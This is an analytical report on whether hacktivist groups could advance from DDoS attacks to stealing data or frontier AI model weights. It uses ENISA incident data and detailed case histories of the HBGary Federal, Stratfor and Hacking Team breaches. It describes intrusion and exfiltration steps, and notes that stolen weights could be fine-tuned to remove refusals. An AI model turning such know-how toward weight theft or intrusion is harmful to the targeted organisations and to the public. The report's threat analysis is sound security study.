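# Whether hacktivists can move from disruption to stealing data and AI models

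## What hacktivists usually do, and what theft demands in addition

Hacktivism is hacking for a political or social cause. Most hacktivists disrupt websites, making them unavailable for a while or defacing them with a slogan, and take nothing from inside. A few have broken into organisations, copied internal documents and published them to harm or expose the owner, which is known as hack-and-leak. The rise of artificial intelligence has made the difference between disruption and theft more important, because a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model. Stealing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, would be far more serious than taking a chatbot offline for an evening, which is a nuisance to the company behind it.

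Hacktivists differ from other attackers more in motive than in method. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, thrill seekers, insiders and hacktivists, and defines hacktivists by their political or social ideology. Lohn writes that they tend to have less money and less technical skill, and that they destroy things less often than states or criminals do. Lohn also warns that one organisation can belong partly to two of these categories. Hacktivист groups do so often enough to matter. Some sell ransomware on the side and some take government money, so part of their capability comes from outside the cause.

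### From free information to state alignment

*From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson et al., 2025) divides the history of hacktivism into three eras. The Digital Utopia Era began in the mid-1980s with groups such as Cult of the Dead Cow in the United States and the Chaos Computer Club in Germany. They campaigned for privacy and free access to information, and exposed security holes in commercial software to make its users safer. When another group, the Legion of the Underground, declared war on Iraq and China in the late 1990s, Cult of the Dead Cow and the Chaos Computer Club signed a joint statement condemning the declaration.

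In the Anti-Establishment Era, from the mid-2000s, hacktivists turned against governments and corporations. Anonymous, WikiLeaks and LulzSec had different principles but shared a cynicism about the powerful, and they mostly reacted to events, such as an act of censorship or an injustice in the news. Some attacks were only for amusement. During this period, members of Anonymous broke into the security contractor HBGary Federal and published its email.

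Derbyshire and colleagues call the next period the Establishment Era and describe it as an about-turn. Since Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, many groups have campaigned on behalf of governments, sometimes under a state's direction and sometimes only with its tolerance. The Syrian Electronic Army targeted opposition groups and critical media in the interests of the Assad regime. From 2022 the groups grew bolder, and a few attacked operational technology, the control systems that run machinery. Predatory Sparrow, purportedly a pro-Israel group, attacked three Iranian steelmakers in June 2022, with physical effects. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacked industrial controllers and left one water supplier unable to serve 180 customers for two days.

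Those operations are harder than flooding a website. Derbyshire and colleagues say that developing the skills takes substantial resources for any group without outside support, from a state, for example. When a self-described hacktivist group carries out such an operation, its sponsor may therefore deserve part of the credit.

State funding does not always make hacktivists more sophisticated, though. US prosecutors allege that the Russian government backed two well-known pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, but the support they describe mainly paid for more disruption. The Department of Justice says in *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups* that the Cyber Army spent some of its funding on subscriptions to services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Prosecutors also allege that an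 organisation Russia's president established by order in 2018 helped to develop NoName057(16)'s own flooding program. A defendant in both cases has pleaded not guilty.

### How much of it is disruption

Lohn gives defacements and leaks of incriminating data as the typical hacktivist attacks, but incident counts suggest that hacktivists usually use a cruder method, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a service so much traffic that real users cannot reach it.

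Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from the twelve months to June 2025 for *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the EU cybersecurity agency's yearly survey of attacks on EU countries and organisations. They attributed 79% of the incidents, about 3,850, to hacktivists. Of these, 91.5% were DDoS attacks, 5.1% were claimed intrusions (unauthorised access to the inside of a system) and 3.4% were data breaches. At least 88 groups therefore produced just under 200 claimed intrusions and about 130 data breaches across the EU in a year. The true numbers may be lower, since hacktivists exaggerate. Boutemeur and colleagues also place hacktivists at the margin of intrusion activity, well behind criminals and states.

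Most of the DDoS attacks caused no confirmed disruption. For Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, the most effective of the leading groups, about 1.5% of attacks led to a confirmed slowdown or outage. NoName057(16) claimed far more attacks than any other group but caused almost no confirmed outages. Boutemeur and colleagues take this as a sign that its campaigns are partly information operations, which would mean that announcing an attack matters more to the group than the attack itself.

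The typical case involving an AI company is the series of outages that hit ChatGPT on 8 November 2023. In *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), OpenAI attributed them to traffic resembling a DDoS attack, and SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* linked them to a group called Anonymous Sudan. US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, which had launched more than 35,000 attacks in a year, according to Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024).

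In the newest edition of the ENISA survey, covering 2025, DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of all incidents, compared with 76.7% in the previous edition, and unauthorised access made up 39.5% (ENISA, 2026). These figures do not reliably show a move towards break-ins, because the two editions measure different things, as *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) points out. ENISA had widened the range of cybercrime it tracks to include data breaches and fraud, which lowers the share of everything else, and had redrawn its categories of intrusion. Ideology still drove 57.3% of the 8,257 incidents, and *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that hacktivists were behind much of the DDoS activity. Hinton also quotes ENISA's verdict that the ideological attacks "did not result in large-scale or significant impact".

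These surveys are biased towards attacks that are easy to see, so they can miss theft. ENISA works mainly from open sources, and a DDoS attack is visible at once, often because the attackers boast about it. Spying can take from six months to more than four years to discover. Thefts by hacktivists who publish what they steal will eventually be counted, but thefts that are still under way or that the thieves keep quiet about will not. Counting incidents also gives a ten-minute outage the same weight as the loss of a company's entire mail archive. The figures are therefore good evidence about typical hacktivists but poor evidence about the few most capable ones, who are the ones that matter for the theft of model weights.

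### The steps of a theft

A public website has to accept requests from anyone, so an attacker with enough machines can overwhelm it with a DDoS attack without understanding how the victim's network works. Both the machines and the know-how are easy to get. NoName057(16) recruits volunteers through a platform called DDoSia, which directs the traffic. Other attackers rent DDoS-for-hire services. Police from 15 countries shut down 27 of these services in a single operation in October 2024.

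To steal data or a model, hacktivists first need a way into the victim's systems, and the methods are usually ordinary. In the incidents that Boutemeur and colleagues studied, phishing, which tricks someone into giving up a password or running a malicious program, was the entry route in about 60% of cases, and software flaws in 21.3%. Nearly 70% of the cases involving software flaws ended in an intrusion, against 27% of the phishing cases, though the outcome of most phishing cases was unknown. A capable amateur can use either route if any victim will do. Lohn lists the freedom to choose whom to strike, and when, among attackers' standing advantages. A group that wants to embarrass an industry can try fifty firms and enter the weakest, but one that wants a particular company's model gives up that choice of target.

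An intruder typically starts with one employee's account or one server at the edge of the network, and the permissions that come with it rarely extend to the data or models they want. Getting further means acquiring other people's permissions, which requires understanding how organisations manage accounts, which systems trust which, and where administrators cut corners. This may take an hour on a badly run network, but the intruder may never manage it if the owners have isolated parts of the network from one another.

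The intruder also doesn't know how the network is laid out. Boutemeur and colleagues sorted reported attacker behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, and found a dense cluster of techniques for looking around, such as listing machines, files and shared folders. Email is fairly easy to find because every company has a mail system and most are similar, but an intruder who wants something only one company has built must first learn how that company built it.

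The next step is exfiltration, or moving the data out. The thief needs somewhere to put the data and enough time to send it, and security staff look for large transfers to unfamiliar destinations. Boutemeur and colleagues found fewer reports of collection and exfiltration than of the activities that precede them. This may be because many intruders never get that far, or because investigators find these stages harder to reconstruct.

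A thief must do all of this unnoticed, and the habits of hacktivism are a handicap here. A DDoS attack works even while the victim watches, and its purpose is publicity. A thief inside a network leaves traces with every wrong password and unusual login, and must avoid notice until the job is done. Intruders set up several footholds so that losing one does not end the operation, but each foothold gives defenders something else to find. Two of the arguments Lohn collected for a defender's advantage apply especially to a slow theft: attacks take time, and defenders can observe their own networks. A sustained intrusion, in which the attacker stays inside a defended network for weeks or months while working towards a chosen target, also requires an organisation that lasts. Many of the groups in ENISA's survey appeared in response to some event, claimed attacks for a few days or weeks, and vanished.

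An insider, someone with legitimate access who misuses it or lends it to others, can make much of this unnecessary. Lohn notes that insiders can do great damage with modest technical ability because they already have access. Hacktivists may recruit them. An employee may know where the files are, have permission to open them, and appear to anyone monitoring the network to be doing normal work. Insiders accounted for only 0.8% of the entry routes in the 2025 survey, but the possibility of their help means that a group's lack of skill does not rule out theft.

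### Model weights and email archives

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers and combines them with a very long list of stored numbers, called weights, to predict what text should come next. Training sets the weights through small repeated adjustments that improve the predictions. For a frontier model this takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the finished weights takes almost none. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. If a developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can use the model only through the company's own service, and the company can refuse requests or close accounts. A thief with a copy would face no such limits, and could train the model further so that it no longer refuses to help with dangerous things.

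Stealing such a file differs from stealing email in several ways, most of which make the theft harder. The most obvious difference is size. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would be two terabytes and take about 44 hours to transfer over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second. Many hackers could manage a transfer that long from a careless victim, but it would have to run, in one stretch or in pieces, from machines that have little need to send data to outside parties.

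An email thief who is interrupted may still have something worth publishing, since even half an archive may include the damning messages. Half a set of model weights is close to useless, because each stage of the model's calculation feeds the next. Email is also easier to reach, because every employee has it and an attacker can start with almost any employee's account. Few people need to copy a model's weights directly, although a company that serves customers from many data centres has to keep working copies in all of them and guard each one.

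Finally, stolen model weights are harder to use than stolen emails, which anyone can read. Running a frontier model requires expensive processors and software that matches the model's design, and the thief must either steal that software too or rebuild it. A leaked email can also show that an executive lied, while opening a file of weights reveals nothing of that sort, so a hacktivist who published weights would need a cause that benefits from giving people the model's capabilities.

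### What to ask of each case

One can better judge whether a hacktivist group could manage such a theft by asking the same questions about each case in which hacktivists stole something large. Public counts of incidents cannot show this.

How much skill a theft shows depends on how the attackers got in, how long they stayed, how much they took, and whether anyone noticed the data leaving. Exploiting a flaw that the victim neglected to fix takes patience and some luck, whereas finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown even to the software's maker, takes expertise. Emptying a server over a weekend does not show that a group can stay hidden for three months.

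The strength of the victim's defences probably matters most, but accounts of famous hacks tend to leave it out. A huge leak from a firm with nobody monitoring its network is weak evidence that hacktivists could steal from a firm with staff monitoring its network day and night. Outside help also matters, because an insider, a criminal partner or a state may have supplied the ability for which the hacktivists took credit. These details help considerably in placing a group on the five-class scale of attacker capability devised by RAND, an American research organisation.

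The last question is why the attackers stopped. Those who left because they had everything they wanted may have been able to go further, while those whom a defender forced out had reached their limit, at least against that defender.

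## LulzSec and AntiSec: from HBGary Federal to Stratfor, 2011–2012

Between February 2011 and March 2012, a small group from Anonymous broke into dozens of companies, police forces and government agencies and published much of what they took. They worked first as Internet Feds, then as LulzSec (short for Lulz Security, "lulz" being laughs at someone else's expense) and finally, with new recruits, as AntiSec. Their campaign is unusually well documented because one of the leaders became an FBI informant and recorded the others' chats, which prosecutors later quoted at length.

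### HBGary Federal, February 2011

HBGary Federal was a three-person firm that sold security services to the US government. A larger sister company, HBGary Inc., owned a tenth of it. By early 2011 HBGary Federal was short of money, and its chief executive, Aaron Barr, hoped to win contracts by announcing that he had worked out who led Anonymous. The *Financial Times* printed the claim on Friday 4 February. The journalist Parmy Olson (2012) reports in *Anonymous strikes back* that Barr expected Anonymous to take his firm's website down for a couple of days at worst, and that Greg Hoglund, the founder of HBGary Inc., was also bracing for a DDoS attack. Their expectation matched what Anonymous usually did, but four members who had read the article met in a private chat room and looked for a way to break in.

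The attackers found a flaw in the firm's website. An outside developer had custom-built its publishing system, which did not properly check visitors' input before passing it to a database. This weakness, called SQL injection, let attackers insert their own commands and read private tables. Injection flaws topped the standard list of web application weaknesses at the time. In *HBGary hack*, the security analyst Bojan Zdrnja (2011) thought this one was so simple that the attackers might have used a ready-made tool. Routine testing of the site would very likely have found the flaw first.

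One of the database tables held the hashed passwords of the people who could edit the site. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that is easy to compute but hard to turn back into the original. The site used a fast, outdated hashing method and added no salt, extra data mixed into each password so that attackers cannot look up its hash in a precomputed table. *Cascades* (2016), a teaching case study from the Open Technology Institute, explains that salting the hashes or choosing stronger passwords would have defeated such precomputed tables. Even so, nobody in the group could crack the three executives' hashes they had picked out. Olson writes that they posted the hashes on a public forum, where strangers cracked them within a couple of hours.

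Barr used the same password for his email, his Twitter account and nearly everything else, and his second-in-command, Ted Vera, also reused passwords. If they had used separate passwords for the website, the attackers would probably have only defaced the homepage, which is about what Barr had feared. Instead, the attackers were reading his email by Friday night.

A reused password also let the attackers log in to a server that HBGary Inc. kept for technical support. LinuxSecurity reported that they then exploited a known, unpatched flaw on that server. If the company had installed the update, the attackers would have had only an ordinary user's access.

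Barr administered the company's email, so his password let the attackers reset the passwords of other mailboxes, including Hoglund's. If the administrator's powers had been kept in a separate account, the attackers could have opened only the mailboxes whose passwords they already had. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, would have made the stolen password useless on its own.

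Finally, the attackers used Hoglund's account to email the administrator of rootkit.com, a security research site that Hoglund ran. Posing as Hoglund, they said they were abroad and in a hurry, and asked for remote access and a new password. The administrator agreed, even though they also had to ask for Hoglund's username. A phone call to Hoglund would have exposed the trick. Zdrnja found the deception the most impressive part of the operation and at first thought it had yielded the email archives. A reader pointed out that rootkit.com was a separate site and that the emails had come from the support server and the email service. The deception gave the attackers the site's user list and humiliated Hoglund, but they could have stolen the emails without it.

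All this took a weekend. On Saturday Barr noticed extra traffic on the website but mistook it for the start of a DDoS attack. He didn't understand what had happened until around midday on Sunday, when the attackers changed his password and his phone stopped fetching mail. The group never had to hide from a competent security team, because nobody had been watching for data leaving.

That evening they replaced the firm's homepage and linked to an archive of 68,000 emails from three executives, more than 40,000 of them Barr's. The emails showed that HBGary Federal and two other security firms had drawn up proposals for a law firm, Hunton & Williams, whose clients included Bank of America and the US Chamber of Commerce. The proposals included attacks on the WikiLeaks website and disinformation to discredit journalists who supported WikiLeaks, including Glenn Greenwald, then at *Salon*.

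The attackers didn't know any of this when they broke in. Olson attributes the attack to revenge, a taste for bullying, and alarm at Barr's list of suspects, which the attackers thought would get innocent people arrested. People who read the archive made the public-interest case for the leak afterwards. Email suits this kind of hacktivism because a group can steal it without knowing what it contains, then search it for a scandal.

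In an interview reproduced in WHID's *HBGary Federal Hacked by Anonymous* (2011), an entry in a database of web attacks, Hoglund credited the intruders with real skills and contrasted them with the usual Anonymous attackers. He had an obvious reason to rate them highly, since they had just beaten his company. Still, they improvised well, moving from one small opening to the next and imitating Hoglund convincingly. But ordinary precautions would have stopped every technique they needed.

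### LulzSec's fifty days

Encouraged by the publicity, Hector Monsegur, a New Yorker who called himself Sabu and had been hacking since 1999, formed LulzSec with five others in May 2011. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes a clear division of labour in its *Government's Notice of Intent to Move Pursuant to Section 5K1.1(A)(1)-(5)* (2014), which asked for leniency for Monsegur. He searched code for weaknesses. "Kayla", who posed as a sixteen-year-old girl but was a British man named Ryan Ackroyd, specialised in tricking people into giving up their logins. "Tflow" studied what the others brought in and told them what to do next, "AVUnit" supplied servers, and "Pwnsauce" did some of the same work as Monsegur and Ackroyd. "Topiary" wrote the announcements and gave the interviews. Olson describes him as the weakest hacker of the original four, but the group relied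 on attention and needed him as much as the others.

Their victims had little in common. LulzSec broke into the American broadcaster PBS and defaced its website in retaliation for a documentary about WikiLeaks. It stole customer records from Sony Pictures and the video game company Bethesda Softworks, files about the structure of Nintendo's computer systems, and confidential information from the Atlanta chapter of InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private industry. It also hacked the US Senate's website and took the CIA's public website offline. As before, the group usually got in through SQL injection. Most of what it took came from databases directly behind public websites, which it could reach without going deeper into the victims' networks.

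LulzSec did steal data from Sony Pictures and Bethesda, but its own figures should be treated with caution. It claimed to have compromised more than a million accounts at Sony Pictures, while the company put the number at about 37,500. *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group "Lulzsec" Sentenced*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives around 100,000 for Sony Pictures and about 200,000 for Bethesda.

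According to prosecutors, during the Internet Feds period a journalist gave the group a login to the Tribune Company, an American media business, hoping to be invited to its private chats. Monsegur tried the login and confirmed that it could give access to the company's entire system. The group got the login without hacking, and had not recruited or paid this insider.

On 26 June LulzSec announced that it was disbanding after fifty days. A member told the Associated Press that both the press and LulzSec itself were getting bored of the group. By then Monsegur had been working for the FBI for nearly three weeks.

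### AntiSec and Jeremy Hammond

LulzSec members and others from Anonymous had started Operation Anti-Security, or AntiSec, in June. It was more plainly political and targeted police forces, governments and the firms that served them. Its most active hacker was Jeremy Hammond, a Chicago anarchist who had spent time in federal prison for breaking into a politically conservative website and stealing its credit card data.

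Hammond came to LulzSec with confidential files he had copied from the Arizona Department of Public Safety, the state's police agency, and wanted help publicising them. The releases included home addresses and phone numbers of officers and their spouses. One retired officer and his wife received hundreds of harassing calls. The agency had to shut down its external email server and its fingerprint identification system while it dealt with the damage. The *Government's Memorandum of Law with Respect to Sentencing* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2013) also records a disagreement within the group. Jake Davis, the real Topiary, later told the BBC that he thought this leak had gone much too far.

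AntiSec claimed to have stolen data from more than fifty police departments, but it did not need a separate break-in for each one. One of Hammond's victims was an Arkansas marketing company that maintained several law-enforcement websites, so a single break-in could add multiple departments to the total.

Hammond may also have had a better tool than SQL injection. Prosecutors say that he and a few associates had learned to exploit a flaw in one application, which let them into many servers. On the FBI's instructions, Monsegur tried to find out how they did it, but failed. The flaw could have been a zero-day, but prosecutors do not call it one, and their description fits a known but unpatched flaw equally well.

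### Stratfor, December 2011

Strategic Forecasting, or Stratfor, was a private intelligence firm in Austin, Texas, that sold analysis by subscription. Its customers included companies, police officers, soldiers and government agencies. A hacker using the name Hyrriiya was the first to break into the firm's systems and told Monsegur on 4 December. Monsegur, by then an informant, told Hammond the next day.

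Hyrriiya told Hammond that they could reach only one database, and Hammond took over. On 14 December, nine days after first hearing the company's name, he told a partner that another eight hours' work had given him complete control and that it was "time to feast upon their spools", meaning the email archives. AntiSec kept that control for ten days, until it chose to reveal itself on Christmas Eve.

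Stratfor's weak security made the rest of the attack easy. In *Sealed Complaint*, the sworn statement of the case against Hammond, FBI agent Milan Patel says that the firm stored customers' card numbers in clear text, along with the security codes from the backs of the cards. It scrambled customers' passwords, but with the same outdated method as HBGary Federal's website. The attackers stole about 60,000 card numbers, account records for some 860,000 customers and registered users, and internal company documents. They also took the staff's email, more than five million messages according to The World (2016).

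Prosecutors put the total at no less than 200 gigabytes, and the group struggled to move it. In a chat on 19 December, one of Hammond's partners mentioned a file of about 200 gigabytes and said he did not know how they would copy it. Hammond was unsure whether an earlier copy had finished, and did not want to log in and check during Stratfor's business hours. A week later the email archive turned out to be faulty, and the group was short of servers with enough space. Hammond proposed renting some with the stolen cards. Transferring 200 gigabytes takes about four and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, and the two-terabyte model considered earlier is ten times that size. Storage and bandwidth have become far cheaper since 2011, so a similar group would have less trouble with the same volume today. But these intruders were capable, and they still found breaking in easier than getting the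 data out and into a usable form.

They began using the stolen cards almost at once, and Patel traces at least $700,000 in unauthorised charges to the cards between 6 December and early February. Some of the charges were donations to charities, in keeping with the group's Robin Hood theme of "LulzXmas". Hammond also wrote that he hoped Stratfor would go bankrupt. On 24 December he defaced the firm's website and, minutes later, deleted the data on its servers, including the stored email and the archive of its published analysis. The group claimed to have wiped the backups too.

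Stratfor survived the attack, so prosecutors exaggerated when they wrote that it had effectively destroyed the company. The website was down for about six weeks. The response cost more than $1 million, and Stratfor estimated that it lost at least as much again in revenue. In June 2012 it settled a class action by its customers for a reported $1.75 million.

WikiLeaks published the emails as the *Global Intelligence Files*. Hammond had worried about how to release them, because he expected that hardly anyone would download such a large archive and thought people would need to browse it on the web. His partners also considered giving it to media outlets to analyse. For a hack-and-leak of this size, the publisher could make the material accessible to readers in a way the hackers could not.

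### Could the FBI have stopped it?

The Stratfor hack is imperfect evidence of what hacktivists can do by themselves, because the FBI was monitoring Monsegur throughout. It recorded everything he typed and had a camera in his home. Hammond told reporters from prison that the bureau could have stopped him. The Daily Dot's *How an FBI informant orchestrated the Stratfor hack* (2014), based on sealed chat logs, presents Monsegur as the organiser. In the logs, Monsegur tells Hyrriiya that Stratfor would be perfect for AntiSec and asks for access. He also brings the target to Hammond, with two stolen card numbers as a sample, and invites Hyrriiya into the group's private chat room.

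Prosecutors have conceded some of this. The FBI had earlier told the *New York Times* that Hammond told Monsegur about Stratfor, but by Hammond's sentencing the U.S. Attorney's Office accepted that Monsegur had told Hammond. It argued that the introduction mattered less than what Hammond did with it, because Hammond could get control of the network and Hyrriiya could not. Prosecutors also acknowledged that Monsegur had supplied chat rooms and a server for the stolen data at the FBI's direction. They argued that the chat rooms and server had given the FBI evidence and let it warn the card companies, and that the FBI had notified Stratfor as soon as it learned of the breach.

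The government has the better case on the narrower question of who broke in. Hammond pleaded guilty, and his own messages describe the work. Hanni Fakhoury, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the Daily Dot that entrapment would depend on whether the FBI had tricked Hammond into the attack, which does not appear to have happened. The word "orchestrated" also suggests a plan, but the Daily Dot itself says it is unclear whether the FBI told Monsegur to set up the attack or he acted on his own.

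The complaint that the FBI could have prevented most of the damage is harder to answer. The bureau knew about the intrusion at least eight days before Hammond had full control and eighteen days before he wiped the servers. It may not have been able to arrest him in December, since prosecutors say he was not identified until the following March, but it could have had Monsegur withhold the target or pressed Stratfor to take its servers offline. Stratfor's chairman, George Friedman, confirmed that the FBI made contact in early December and asked the firm to cooperate with its investigation, which meant not telling customers about the theft. Friedman said he could accept this because the FBI told him it had already given the card companies a list of the stolen cards. Yet on 26 December one of the group remarked that German cards were still working. Stratfor also bears some responsibility, since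 it had nearly three weeks' warning and still lost its data and its servers.

Protecting the informant probably explains much of the delay, though no FBI document states this. A related dispute supports this explanation. Cameron's *An FBI informant led hacks against 30 countries* cites leaked logs as evidence that Monsegur directed attacks on foreign targets in early 2012, and Hammond has accused the FBI of using him to gather information on foreign governments' websites. Prosecutors called the accusation baseless, but said the FBI told those governments about the weaknesses only after Hammond's arrest, once it could reveal Monsegur's role without harming the investigation.

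Hammond did the technical work at Stratfor, but someone else found the victim, gained initial access and provided some of the storage. The hack therefore showed less capability than a self-sufficient team would need, and it fits the lower classes of RAND's scale better than the upper ones.

### Infiltration and arrest

Outside researchers published Monsegur's surname, slightly misspelt, in March 2011, and FBI agents came to his home on 7 June. He confessed, went through his files with them that night, and was back online within hours.

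That speed mattered because LulzSec had prepared for an arrest. Its members planned to destroy evidence and disband if they learned that one of them was in custody, or if anyone stayed out of touch for too long. They expected a captured member to disappear, but Monsegur kept chatting as usual, so the others carried on and told him what they were doing.

None of the other five core members had been identified when Monsegur began cooperating. At the FBI's direction, he asked them harmless-looking questions about their lives and persuaded some to send him logs of past break-ins. Police later found the same files on their computers, which tied each alias to a person. Prosecutors credit Monsegur with helping to convict eight people, though one of those cases had yet to come to trial when they wrote. The FBI estimated that his information had disrupted or prevented at least 300 attacks, but this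 figure comes from a request for leniency and is hard to check. *Hacker Helped Disrupt 300 Web Attacks, Prosecutors Say* (Weiser and Mazzetti, 2014) reported that Hammond's lawyer disputed the government's account of Monsegur's role.

Hammond hid his connection with Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and used at least eight aliases. But over several months he told Monsegur that he had been in New York for the Republican convention of 2004, had served time in a federal prison, was on probation, and ate food that others had thrown away. Each detail matched police records or what officers had seen while watching him. Agents then watched his house in Chicago and recorded when Tor traffic started and stopped there. When Hammond went out, his alias usually went offline. They arrested him on 5 March 2012 with his laptop open and logged into the network of another victim,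 the security company Panda.

The sentences varied greatly by country and by whether the defendant had cooperated. Hammond received ten years, the maximum for the offence he had admitted, plus three years of supervised release. He described his hacking as civil disobedience, but the judge, Loretta Preska, said he had simply "hacked into websites he disagreed with politically", Katersky (2013) reported. British courts gave Ackroyd 30 months, Davis 24, and Ryan Cleary, an associate of the group, 32. Mustafa Al-Bassam (Tflow) received a suspended sentence of 20 months. In Ireland, Darren Martyn (Pwnsauce) and another associate, Donncha O'Cearrbhail, received probation and fines. Monsegur had faced about 22 to 26 years under federal guidelines, but received no prison time beyond the seven months he had already served, most of it for posting online without permission while on bail. Nobody has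 publicly identified AVUnit.

Two days after the arrests, unknown hackers defaced Panda's website in revenge, probably using access that Hammond had shared. Anonymous went on attacking websites, but this team was finished, thirteen months after its first major theft. Dividing the work had made the team more capable than any one member, but it also meant that each member relied on people they had never met to stay silent. A slower theft, requiring months inside a defended network and more specialists, would increase that risk. Phineas Fisher, the next hacktivist to steal a security company's data in bulk, avoided it by working alone, and no police force has publicly identified the hacker.

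## Phineas Fisher's breaches of Gamma Group and Hacking Team

Phineas Fisher, a pseudonymous hacker, broke into two rival companies that sold spyware to governments, Gamma Group in 2014 and Hacking Team in 2015, and published the products of both. The Hacking Team breach is the strongest evidence that a single hacktivist can carry out a sustained intrusion. Fisher spent six weeks inside the company's network and stole the source code of its main product.

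### Gamma Group, August 2014

Gamma sold governments FinFisher, a set of programs for spying on people's computers and phones. In early August 2014 a parody Twitter account, @GammaGroupPR, began posting the company's internal documents, and a Reddit user called PhineasFisher claimed to have taken 40 gigabytes of data from Gamma's networks. Meister reported in *Gamma FinFisher hacked* that the account had published release notes, price lists and source code. Abid (2014) reported in *Massive Leak Opens New Investigation of FinFisher Surveillance Tools in Pakistan* that the full download contained the entire customer support portal, including customers' correspondence with staff, and all the software the company sold.

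Gamma had denied selling its products to Bahrain, but Global Voices reported that the leak contradicted this. It also reported that the targets in the leak appeared to include two members of the commission that investigated Bahrain's 2011 crackdown on protesters. Other records showed customers using FinFisher on computers in the United States, according to ProPublica's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Used to Snoop on U.S. Computers*.

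A support portal has to accept connections from customers, which makes it easier to reach than a company's internal systems. The Gamma theft is therefore weaker evidence of Fisher's ability than the later theft from Hacking Team, Gamma's main competitor. The Gamma theft also served as a warning to the rest of the industry, and Hacking Team had more than nine months to act on it.

### Six weeks inside Hacking Team

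Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold spyware called Remote Control System (RCS) to police forces and intelligence agencies. On the night of 5 July 2015, Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and posted a link to about 400 gigabytes of its files. The following April, Fisher published a guide in Spanish explaining the attack. Motherboard (2016) noted that nobody could verify the details, because neither the company nor the Italian authorities had disclosed anything. Better evidence came two years later, from sealed court documents in the Italian investigation that reporters obtained for *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* (Motherboard, 2018).

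Fisher got into Hacking Team's network through a device at its edge. In the guide, Fisher claimed to have used a zero-day and withheld the details because the flaw was still unpatched. Investigators dated the break-in to 22 May and traced it to an outdated firewall and virtual private network, which staff used to connect from outside. The administrators had already installed a newer firewall, but the old one was still running for a single user. Former employees blamed the chief executive, David Vincenzetti, saying he had refused to upgrade.

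Both versions can be true if they concern the same device, because old equipment can contain a flaw its maker doesn't know about. A software update would not have fixed such a flaw, but switching off the old firewall would have kept Fisher out.

Once inside, Fisher found more ordinary weaknesses. SC Magazine's *Hacker behind Hacking Team breach publishes how-to guide* reports that Hacking Team had left some databases open without a login. The databases held audio that RCS had recorded, and Fisher remarked that the staff "were spying on themselves without meaning to". According to the guide, Fisher then found an administrator's password in poorly protected backups and used it to get into the company's email. Fisher copied the email during the attack rather than at the end, because every further step risked discovery.

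Investigators found that on 6 June Fisher got into the computers of both system administrators and copied 290 gigabytes, most of the data later made public. Copying that much in 24 hours requires an average of about 27 megabits per second, yet nobody reacted. One former employee told Motherboard that Fisher had caught an administrator playing *World of Warcraft*, and that this administrator failed to notice the intrusion for weeks.

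Hacking Team kept its source code on a separate development network, which should have been much harder to reach. Fisher recorded one administrator's keystrokes to learn his passwords. The administrators had installed a bridge from the commercial network because they did not want to walk to another floor to manage the development network. Fisher reached the source code through this bridge on 21 June and, according to the investigators, stole it on 4 July. A former employee said Fisher would never have reached the code without the bridge.

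Fisher told Motherboard that there was then nothing left to steal, and published everything soon afterwards. No defender had forced Fisher out.

### What the investigation confirmed

The court documents support the most important part of Fisher's story. Someone stayed in the network for 44 days, took over the administrators' computers and crossed into the part of the company that held its source code.

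The claim that Fisher used a zero-day still rests on Fisher's own account. If the flaw was already known, the break-in took much less expertise. Fisher also estimated the work at about 100 hours. Spread over the time Fisher spent inside the network, that is a little over two hours a day, which someone with a job could manage. But the estimate covers moving around the network and collecting the data, and may leave out the time spent finding a way in.

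The investigators also did not establish that Fisher worked alone. They wrote of "an organization" that had used "scientifically and maniacally" careful methods to avoid identification, which Fisher found funny. CCDCOE's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, leaves open whether one hacker or an organisation was responsible. However, none of the known stages required a team. Fisher did them one after another over six weeks, using standard tools for testing a network's security.

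Daniele Milan, then Hacking Team's operations manager, told the investigators that nobody was responsible for updating software and that the company had not wanted security to slow development. Marco Valleri, the former chief technology officer, told them the company had let its internal security fall into disarray while it focused on the business. As at HBGary Federal, basic precautions would have stopped much of the attack, but Fisher had to go deeper into the network and stay hidden for far longer than HBGary Federal's attackers did.

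### What publication did

The files showed that Hacking Team had sold spyware to Sudan, Ethiopia and Bahrain, according to Virus Bulletin's *Little sympathy for breached Hacking Team* (2015), and that the FBI had spent $775,000 on RCS, according to Tripwire's *Hacking Team Breach Reveals Nation State, Corporate Customers*. Associated Press' *Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case* says the leak set off spying scandals in Cyprus and South Korea. Fisher did little of the analysis; security researchers around the world who disliked the company went through the files together, which Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015) described as it happened.

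The files also contained zero-days. Anyone who downloaded the archive could use them to break into other people's computers until the software's makers wrote fixes and users installed them. Government hackers and criminals have since used some of the RCS source code. When Motherboard raised this in 2018, Fisher showed no regret and said the real threat was the government hacking tools that were still secret. The argument has some merit, because the leak let software makers fix flaws that Hacking Team's customers would otherwise have kept exploiting. But in the meantime, criminals attacked people who had no part in the dispute.

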